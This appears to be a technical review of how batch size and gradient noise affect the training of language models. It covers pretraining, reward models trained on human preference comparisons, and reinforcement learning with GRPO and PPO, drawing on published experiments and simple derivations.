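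The gradients of individual examples may also vary more as training goes on. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) tested this by moving the weights of three OLMo 2 models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, away from their initial values in random directions, without any training. The gradient noise increased with distance. The noise scale could therefore rise during a run both because the average gradient shrinks and because the variance grows. However, training doesn't move the weights in random directions, so it is unclear how much the variance grows in a real run.

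Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, so their gradients are correlated. If any two of $n$ tokens have a gradient correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent tokens would. With a correlation of 0.001, averaging over a passage of 4,096 tokens would reduce the noise only as much as averaging about 800 independent ones.

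In practice, tokens still seem to be a better unit than sequences. Schaipp compared two sets of training runs, one with sequences twice as long as the other's, and the ranges of good batch sizes roughly matched when measured in tokens.

### Branching a training run

Merrill and colleagues avoid the assumptions behind the noise scale by testing batch sizes directly on a partly trained model. They start several copies from a checkpoint of OLMo 1B or OLMo 7B, whose training data are public, and train each copy on 2 billion more tokens with a different batch size. They scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam. The critical batch size is the largest one whose final smoothed loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size. They assume that a copy that has caught up after 2 billion tokens won't fall behind later.

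Merrill and colleagues repeated the test at many checkpoints. For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly over roughly the first 50,000 steps, and leveled off around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. OLMo 1B reached half that level by 168 billion tokens of training and the full level by 503 billion. "Near zero" is relative, since the smallest batch they tried at the start of training was 64 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens.

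They also measured the simple noise scale along the same runs by comparing gradients from 1 and from 64 sequences, averaging over 4,096 batches. In both models, it was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. The two followed a similar pattern over time for OLMo 1B, but not for OLMo 7B.

*OpenGNS* also found the noise scale too low, though not by orders of magnitude, for GPT-style models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The paper suggests that Merrill and colleagues measured something closer to the largest batch that does no lasting damage than to the batch at which efficiency drops by a set amount. Their tolerance of 0.01 supports this, because by the scaling law above, a model trained on 600 billion tokens would need about a third more data to lower its loss by that much. A batch size could therefore pass their test while using data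 noticeably less efficiently.

The definition can explain only part of the disagreement, because it affects the critical batch size but not the noise scales, which also seem to disagree. If "several orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100, the OLMo noise scales were at most about 170,000 tokens on the plateau. *OpenGNS* measured 500,000 to 1 million tokens at the end of its best GPT runs. The learning rate may explain some of this gap. Lowering it raises the noise scale, and the *OpenGNS* runs ended at a tenth of their peak learning rate, while the OLMo 1B checkpoints come from early in a 4-trillion-token schedule.

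The critical batch size rises during training, which suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later. To test this, Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B three times, each time on 608 billion tokens and then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate to zero.

| Batch size, in sequences | Steps saved | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024, then 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and 4,096 after 503 billion | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
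| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The warm-up run took 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower loss than the small-batch run. But there was only one run of each kind, and the three final losses are within 0.0073 of each other, less than the tolerance in the branching test. The small-batch model was also slightly better at predicting the correct answers to benchmark questions. The large-batch run's final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, which is surprising because the large batch was far above the measured critical size early in training.

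### More data or a larger model

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained five transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, using Adam and sequences of 512 tokens. Each model's target loss was the loss it reached after training on about 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 256 sequences. They then counted the steps each model needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling, in which doubling the batch size halves the steps.

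A learning-rate schedule normally requires choosing the length of a run in advance. Zhang and colleagues were measuring that length, so they instead kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up and evaluated a running average of the weights. In a separate check on a 151-million-parameter model, the benefit of larger batches was very similar for sequence lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens.

They fitted the number of steps at batch size $B$ with the formula $a + b/B$. The resulting critical batch size was about 745 sequences (380,000 tokens) for the smallest model and 2,530 sequences (1.3 million tokens) for the largest. The fits also give the critical batch size under the 2018 definition, because $b/a$ corresponds to $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. For the largest model, this is about 11,100 sequences (5.7 million tokens), more than four times the figure under the 20% rule.

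The larger models had also trained on more data, so either could have caused the increase. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared models of different sizes after the same 3.07 billion tokens. They also trained a 302-million-parameter model on between 0.28 and 4 times its usual amount of data. With $N$ in millions of parameters and $D$ in millions of tokens, the fitted critical batch sizes in sequences were:

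- $93.2\,N^{0.47}$ when data grew in proportion to model size
- $621\,N^{0.087}$ when the amount of data stayed fixed
- $22.9\,D^{0.47}$ as a function of the amount of data

Ten times as much data roughly triples the critical batch size, while ten times as many parameters on the same data raise it by only about 22%. The similar curves for OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B fit this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that beyond some point, extra width should not change the critical batch size, because very wide networks follow nearly the same training path whatever their exact width. They also argue that in a linear regression problem where noise is the main source of error, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data.

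The scaling law above suggests that, for a model of fixed size, more training can reduce only the term in $D$, which does not depend on $N$. As that term shrinks, the average gradient shrinks too, but the noise from unpredictable text remains. This intuition doesn't fit perfectly with the finding that the noise scale depends mainly on the loss, because a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data. The difference may be too small to matter over the range of sizes tested.

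### Estimates from 2026

Schaipp fitted a formula to 246 earlier training runs and reproduced the same pattern, in which data has a strong effect and model size almost none. The formula also gives an optimal batch size, the one with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, very small batches do worse in practice, although the 2018 trade-off implies that the smallest batch always uses data best. Schaipp estimates the optimum at $0.667\,D^{0.566}$ tokens, where $D$ is the amount of data in tokens. This is about 300,000 tokens for a run of 10 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 1 trillion.

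The batch size doesn't need to be precise, since sizes within roughly a fourfold range waste at most 5% of the computation. Extrapolation is riskier. A formula that Schaipp derives from DeepSeek's 2024 results gives a batch size of 15.5 million tokens for the same trillion-token run.

Several other experiments put the critical batch size for ordinary runs in the millions of tokens. With 10.4 billion training tokens, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best loss varied by no more than 0.001 for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million. The critical batch size was therefore above 2 million. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) found that AdamW's results worsened sharply with batches of about 4 million tokens. It tuned the learning rate only for 1-million-token batches and extrapolated to the others, so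 better tuning might change that threshold.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) found that the critical batch size also depends on the training text, differing among five datasets. The paper defines the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best.

Some developers of large models use larger batches after a warm-up. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token, on 1 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer. The batch grew from 2 million to 25 million tokens, twice the size in the AdamW run used for comparison, and Muon still reached a lower loss. Zhou and colleagues raised the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens in four stages, 125 billion tokens apart, and the loss stayed below that of a run with a constant batch of 4 million. These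 runs show that such batches can work, but not what the critical batch size is.

The values below use different definitions, so differences between rows do not come only from the models or the amount of training.

| Source | Model | Training stage | Quantity | Tokens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 85 million parameters | Full run of 1.7 billion tokens | Critical batch size, 20% rule | 380,000 | 745 of 512 tokens |
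| Zhang and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | Full run of 24.6 billion tokens | Critical batch size, 20% rule | 1.3 million | 2,530 of 512 tokens |
| *OpenGNS* | GPT-style, up to 1 billion parameters | End of 20 billion tokens | Simple noise scale | 0.5–1 million | Equal to 120–240 of 4,096 tokens |
| Merrill and colleagues | OLMo 1B | After 168 billion tokens | Critical batch size, branching | 8.4 million | 2,048 of 4,096 tokens |
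| Merrill and colleagues | OLMo 1B | After 503 billion tokens | Critical batch size, branching | 16.8 million | 4,096 of 4,096 tokens |
| Merrill and colleagues | OLMo 7B | Later checkpoints | Critical batch size, branching | About 16.8 million | About 4,096 of 4,096 tokens |
| *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* | 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active | After warm-up, in a run of 1 trillion tokens | Batch size used | 25 million | About 3,000 of 8,192 tokens |

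## Noise in training a reward model from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single score, then train the network on pairs of responses. Each pair has a single label recording which response someone preferred.

### The gradient of one comparison

The Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert presents as the standard basis for a reward model, turns two rewards into a probability:

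$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If $w$ is the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one, the loss and its gradient are

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \nabla L = -\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla r_w - \nabla r_l\big)$$

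The first factor is the probability the model gave to the choice that was not recorded. It is 0.5 if the model scored the two responses equally, 0.05 if the model gave the recorded choice a 95% probability, and 0.95 if it gave the other choice that probability. The second factor is the difference between the reward gradients of the two responses. It sets the direction of the update, which raises one response's score relative to the other's.

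The second factor also affects the size of the update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, grouped comparisons by the reward model's prediction error and found that, within a group, the gradient was larger when the network represented the two responses very differently. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, but two programs that differ by one logical error have similar ones, so the update is small even when the model ranks the programs wrongly. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations raised accuracy on a benchmark's reasoning questions by more than 5% in some tests.

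### What one label is worth

A near-tie between two responses still produces a sizable gradient. If the reward model scores them equally, the gradient is scaled by 0.5 whichever one the labeler picks. The labeler's choice determines the sign of the update, and labelers pick each response about equally often in a near-tie, so the updates mostly cancel and leave noise.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of labels favor response A, and write each label as $+1$ or $-1$. The mean is $2p - 1$ and the variance is $4p(1-p)$, so the squared signal relative to the variance is

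$$\frac{(2p-1)^2}{4p(1-p)} = \frac{(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}{p(1-p)}$$

| Preference probability $p$ | Reward gap | Squared signal / variance | Labels at which signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 24 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1 |

*Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for networks that plan routes, where the comparisons come from computed costs rather than people. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related bound for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself. If all the response pairs for a prompt are near-ties, the average gradient for that prompt must be small.

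Comparisons between nearly equal outputs still help train a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries and stated how confident they were. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving them out made it worse.

### The noise scale of an idealized reward model

A simple model illustrates what the noise scale of a reward model depends on. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the two responses in a comparison differ by a vector $x$, whose $d$ entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. If the true weights are $w^*$, the reward gap of a random pair has standard deviation $s = |w^*|$. Suppose also that $s$ is small and that training starts with all weights at zero.

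At the start, the surprise is always ½, so the gradient of one comparison is $-\tfrac{1}{2}zx$, where $z$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Its squared length averages $d/4$. For a pair with a small reward gap $\Delta$, the average label is about $\Delta/2$, which makes the average gradient $-\tfrac{1}{4}w^*$, with squared length $s^2/16$. Almost all of the $d/4$ is therefore variance, and

$$B_{\text{simple}} \approx \frac{d/4}{s^2/16} = \frac{4d}{s^2} \text{ comparisons}$$

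With 100 features and $s = 0.5$, so that about 62% of people agree on a typical pair, the noise scale is about 1,600 comparisons. Halving the reward gaps would raise it to 6,400. The curvature is the same in every direction here, so the simple noise scale equals the curvature-weighted one.

As the weights approach $w^*$, the remaining error replaces $s$. Once the model has learned 90% of each weight, the noise scale is 100 times its starting value, for the same reason as in next-token prediction.

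The same quantity determines how many labels a whole run needs. After a fit to $n$ comparisons, the expected squared error of the weights is about $4d/n$, which equals $s^2$ when $n = 4d/s^2$. A dataset no larger than the initial noise scale therefore leaves an error at least as large as the weights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) bounds what a limited number of comparisons can achieve, and its bound also depends on label noise relative to the spread of the true rewards.

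Now suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random, on top of the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model. The average label shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, while the variance of the gradient stays almost the same. The noise scale therefore grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

Flipping 10% of labels multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given error by 1.6, flipping 25% multiplies it by 4, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a matching result for DPO with a simplified policy. The error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, so the number of comparisons that guarantees a given error grows as $d/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The theorem assumes that the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known and that the loss corrects for it.

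### How pretrained features help

A large network's internal representation has thousands of dimensions, but the effective $d$ in $4d/s^2$ can be much smaller because the features are neither independent nor equally variable. If the reward depends on a single direction that accounts for a fraction $f$ of all the variation between responses, repeating the calculation gives $1/f$ in place of $d$. For example, if that direction accounts for 10% of the variation, the effective $d$ is 10, however many dimensions the representation has.

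Pretraining probably lowers the effective $d$ in this way, because a model that predicts text well must already represent things like tone, topic and fluency. Pretraining helps less when the preference depends on a detail that barely changes the representation, as with the two programs that differ by one logical error. If the direction that determines the preference accounts for only 0.1% of the variation, the effective $d$ is 1,000.

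### How often people agree

The percentages in the table are how often two people picked the same response. The last two datasets allow graded preferences and ties, and for these the table gives weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated the kappas in *Diverging Preferences*. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) is the source for the early summarization project.

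| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Early summarization project (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researchers with each other | 60% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| | Labelers hired only for evaluation | 77.3% |
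| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair | kappa 0.39 |

Expertise doesn't seem to raise agreement much. In the summarization project, the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other no more often than their labelers did, and InstructGPT's evaluation labelers, who had not passed a screening test, agreed more often than the labelers who had. Difficulty matters more, since the summarization researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so they could resolve many of their disagreements, although some may have given way without being persuaded.

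Two people who independently pick A with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so their agreement rate differs from the $p$ of the Bradley–Terry model. If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would imply $p \approx 0.84$. The squared signal relative to the variance would then be about 0.85, three times its value at $p = 0.73$.

Pairs are not equally hard, which makes it difficult to judge how good a reward model is. The best possible model would always pick the majority's choice. With 72.6% agreement between labelers, it would match 84% of individual labels if every pair were equally hard, but only 73% if some pairs were coin flips and everyone agreed on the rest. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. These models could therefore have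 been close to the best possible or well short of it.

### Carelessness and taste

Some disagreement is random error. In the summarization data, the majority vote of three labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. If labelers and researchers had all erred independently at the same rate, the majority vote would have matched researchers 78% of the time.

Much of the rest seems to come from differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Prompts with more than one reasonable reading accounted for about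 a fifth of each. Errors in a response, the category closest to carelessness, appeared in 14% and 24%; some annotators may have missed the errors and others weighed them differently. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

Third, the labeler may have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers that reflect no preference.

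Disagreement in the labels adds the same gradient noise whether it comes from taste or error. Suppose 73% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and each comparison goes to a random person. The labels then vary exactly as much as if everyone preferred the shorter answer but chose the longer one by mistake 27% of the time. If the cause is taste, though, more labels, however careful, only give a more precise estimate of a preference that 27% of people don't share. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target even when developers have collected diverse opinions.

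Statistical methods can't easily tell these cases apart either. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator from how consistent their labels are. It reports better results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, an annotator with unusual but perfectly stable tastes could receive a low score. The paper also notes that larger models may tolerate noise better but still not resolve systematic conflicts between annotators.

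### Testing the datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four preference datasets by training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. HH-RLHF and LMSYS contain human choices, UltraFeedback contains AI judgements, and SafeRLHF contains both.

In one test, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels. The models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had reached with the original labels, and the researchers called the datasets "extremely noise invariant". This measure is generous because random guessing also scores well on it. If a model's original accuracy was 70%, guessing would be 50% accurate and so keep 71% of it. The worst result (78.9%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF) would then be an accuracy of only 55%.

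The smaller losses are compatible with flipped labels removing most of the information in a dataset, because accuracy rises slowly with more data. By the formula above, flipping 30% of labels is like dividing the dataset by 6.25, or halving it about 2.6 times. Each doubling of SafeRLHF raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, so the flips should lower it by roughly 6% to 12%. The measured losses on SafeRLHF were 6% to 15%.

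Random flips also preserve the order of most preferences. If 90% of labels favor a response, 66% favor it after a random 30% of all labels are flipped. The trained models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50% in the same way, so a policy trained on such a model would receive smaller reward differences. Without the flips, the models were overconfident. On UltraFeedback, the flips reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086.

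Shen and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn more from pairs of dissimilar responses than from pairs of similar ones. HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Similarity is probably a poor predictor of how useful a label is, because two nearly identical responses can be about equally good, or one can contain a decisive mistake.

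More data often did not help if it came from the wrong source. Training on 10,000 SafeRLHF examples gave a higher score on a general benchmark than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Hou and colleagues enlarged a training set that mixed preferences with correctness labels for mathematics and code, and found that new prompts helped more than extra responses to the same prompts. This would be expected if comparisons that share a prompt have correlated gradients.

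In a newer study, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the share of wrong labels at 1.4% for SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which consists of Reddit users' preferences. The last two figures are hard to take literally. If 48% of labels were random flips, SHP would need about 500 times as many comparisons as a clean dataset. The paper's method scores each response separately, but whether a response was chosen depends on the one it was compared with, so a correct label can be hard to predict.

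### WorldPM

Few experiments have enough human comparisons to show how reward models improve with scale. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived comparisons from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They paired answers to the same question that had different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass on the resulting 15 million or so comparisons.

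The tests fell into three groups:

- **Adversarial tests** contain responses with planted errors, or well-written responses that miss the point. The loss fell as a power of the amount of training data for all three model sizes.
- **Objective tests** have verifiably correct answers, for example in mathematics and code. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
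- **Subjective tests** use preferences from the public, from trained annotators and from GPT-4. The loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, and the largest model did no better than the middle one.

The same models were evaluated on all the tests, so noise in the training labels can't explain this difference. Noise in the test labels explains part of it. If 73% of people prefer one response, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance, so the loss has little room to fall. But this limit would make the loss level off, not rise.

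Overconfidence could make the loss rise. A model that is 95% sure of the response that 73% of people prefer has picked the right response, but its average loss is 0.85, higher than if it had given each response a 50% chance. Wang and colleagues partly tested for this in an analysis that refitted the scale of the scores, which should correct overconfidence, and also adjusted for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more training data still didn't improve results.

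They attribute this to conflicting preferences. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the test judges favored longer answers. This explanation fits the tests with labels from the public and from GPT-4, where adjusting for style changed the results considerably. It fits the trained annotators' test less well, because the adjustment made almost no difference there and the loss was still flat. StackExchange voters may differ from those annotators in ways other than style.

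Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, give a reason to favor some kind of mismatch over a hard limit. They trained models on 26 million comparisons that people and AI models had curated using human-verified labels as a guide. Accuracy on the same public preference test rose from 65.3% with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.6% with 8 billion. They measured accuracy rather than loss and varied model size rather than the amount of data, but the result shows that larger models can predict subjective choices better when their training labels suit the test.

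*WorldPM* also offers indirect evidence about the effective $d$. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on other preference datasets, with and without first training them on StackExchange. With about 7,000 human-labeled comparisons, the StackExchange training raised accuracy on one set of coding questions from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%. Features that already reflect preferences seem to reduce the number of new labels a model needs, although the StackExchange training used millions of votes.

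### Batch sizes in practice

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the gradient noise scale of a reward model or of DPO. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closest, recording the length of each example's gradient while training a model with DPO on UltraFeedback's AI-labeled comparisons. The variance was 5.4 times larger for examples that ranked high on two measures of difficulty than for those that ranked low on both. But the noise scale also depends on the average gradient, which these figures don't include.

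The batch sizes that developers choose are only a rough substitute:

| Training run | Labels | Batch | Steps per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 64,000 human comparisons | 64 comparisons | 1,000 |
| InstructGPT | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | 64 prompts (up to 2,304 comparisons) | 520 |
| *WorldPM*, fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 | 7,000 human comparisons | 128 comparisons | 55 |
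| *WorldPM*, fine-tuning on UltraFeedback | 100,000 AI comparisons | 512 comparisons | 200 |
| *WorldPM*, main runs | 15 million pairs from forum votes | 10,000 comparisons | 1,500 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, final runs | 26 million curated comparisons | 10,240 comparisons | 2,500 |

Batch size grows with the dataset, which suggests that the number of labels limits it more than gradient noise does. With 64,000 comparisons, a batch of 10,000 would allow only about six steps per pass through the data. Liu and colleagues used batches of 256 during development and 10,240 for the final models.

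Wang and colleagues compared batch sizes directly, training a 7-billion-parameter model for 256 steps with batches from 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons. Larger batches gave better results throughout the range. Since the number of steps was fixed, the largest batch also used 16 times as many comparisons as the smallest, so we can't identify a critical batch size from this test. But the results suggest that the noise scale for these forum votes is probably at least several thousand comparisons, unless the learning rate was poorly suited to the smaller batches. If the noise scale were 1,000 comparisons, going from 20,000 to 40,000 would add only about 2% to the progress per step, which would be hard to see.

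The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, or 2,000 per pair, so a batch of 10,000 comparisons holds about 20 million tokens. That is close to the size of the largest pretraining batches, but the batch has only 10,000 labels.

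## Batch sizes in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, the policy has to keep writing new rollouts as it changes, so batch size affects both how much it learns from each rollout and how quickly the hardware can generate them.

Most experiments on this question get their rewards from automatic checks (RLVR) and mostly train with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. The video-game and robot-control experiments below use rewards from a simulator instead.

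### Batch-size invariance

If doubling the batch halved the number of training steps and had no other effect, developers could choose whatever batch size suited their hardware. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, call an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can largely compensate for a change in batch size. They compare runs after the same number of examples, not the same number of steps.

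For plain SGD, the adjustment is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. One step on 200 examples at twice the learning rate is nearly the same as two steps on 100 examples each. The only difference is that the second hundred gradients are computed at the starting point instead of where the first step ended. Far below the critical batch size, this difference hardly matters because one step is mostly noise and barely changes later gradients.

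Adam needs a smaller adjustment to the learning rate. It typically divides each entry of the gradient by about $\sqrt{G_i^2 + \sigma_i^2/B}$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance across examples. When noise dominates, this divisor shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the divisor and doubles the average step. But each new step must cover the distance of four old ones, so the learning rate must also double. In general, it must grow with the square root of the batch size. This rule stops working near the noise scale, where the divisor stops shrinking.

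PPO is more complicated because it collects a large batch of experience and splits it into smaller batches for separate training steps. It also limits how far these steps can move the policy from an earlier version, normally the one that generated the data. If both batch sizes double, that earlier version becomes twice as old, counted in examples, and the limit becomes tighter. Hilton and colleagues instead limited the distance from a moving average of recent policies, whose age they could hold constant.

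They tested this on 16 video games, cutting the number of games running in parallel from 256 to one. The average normalized final score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Without the square-root adjustment, the gap was about 0.7 larger.

### One training step per batch

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* tested the square-root rule on the 30-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The experiments used GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, with 64 to 4,096 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and one training step per batch. All runs used the same hardware. Each run's score was its accuracy on problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

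When plotted against the number of rollouts, the learning curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts stayed roughly within one percentage point of their average. The curves for batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts diverged from the others. The table shows how much training it took to reach about 77% accuracy.

| Prompts per batch | Rollouts per batch | Training steps | Total rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
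| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not adjusted | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

The run with 1,024 prompts used as many rollouts as the run with 128 but took 29% less time, because larger batches make generation more efficient. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware reads the model's weights from memory. When many responses are in progress, each read of the weights can be used for all of them. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts increased generation time by only 53%. The training step took about twice as long, since it already processes many tokens in parallel.

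In the last row, the batch doubled but the learning rate stayed the same. This run needed 67% more rollouts and 42% more time than the 128-prompt run, even though it generated rollouts faster. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found the square-root rule best for GRPO with batches of 8,192 rollouts. Training was slower with a constant learning rate and unstable with one proportional to the batch size.

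The rollout counts are approximate because evaluations were far apart. At the evaluations used for the table, the 2,048-prompt run had reached 79.6% and the 256-prompt run 76.7%, so the true increase at 2,048 prompts is probably less than the 60% in the table.

The length of the gradient gives separate evidence about where noise stops dominating. If the gradient were pure noise, its length would be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic scales. The measured slope from 64 to 1,024 prompts was close to this, at −0.468. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the median length by 0.823, whereas pure noise would have multiplied it by 0.707. If the true gradient was about equally long in all the runs, a noise scale of roughly 30,000 rollouts would explain both measurements.

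By the 2018 trade-off curve, if the noise scale is 30,000, training with batches of 16,384 rollouts should take about 50% more rollouts in total than training with batches of 1,024, which is close to the measured increase. Batches of 8,192 should take over 20% more, but the table shows no increase.

The paper also reports training an internal Tencent model with PPO on mathematics, science and logic questions, but doesn't specify whether a program or a reward model scored the answers. The learning curves for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts agreed, but the curve for 4,096 differed. The slope of the gradient's length was −0.471 up to 2,048 rollouts, but doubling the batch to 4,096 multiplied the length by 0.905, and no single noise scale fits both figures. Perhaps more rollouts could not average out some of the remaining variation, or the true gradient differed between the runs.

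### Several training steps per batch

Generating rollouts requires a lot of compute, so developers often take several training steps on each batch, as InstructGPT's did. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO and PPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. They also clip this ratio, so that a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction its reward favors.

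Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, studied this case with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They used GRPO with automatically checked answers, took eight training steps per batch and set learning rates by the square-root rule. They clipped ratios below 0.8 or above 1.28. They compared batches of 512 and 4,096 rollouts at three learning rates and estimated a critical batch size from the difference.

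| Learning rate at 512 rollouts | Rollouts needed for 15% accuracy, batch of 4,096 relative to 512 | Implied critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.40 × | 9,300 rollouts |
| 0.000005 | 1.72 × | 4,000 rollouts |
| 0.00001 | 2.34 × | 1,900 rollouts |

A 7-billion-parameter model and a second set of mathematics problems gave similar results, and the larger batch needed about twice as many rollouts. For a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model, the larger batch needed about six times as many.

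Even with one training step per batch, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 20% to 45% more rollouts with the larger batch. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed at most 20% more over a similar range. The models, problems and learning rates all differed, so a range of batch sizes that works for one training run may not work for another.

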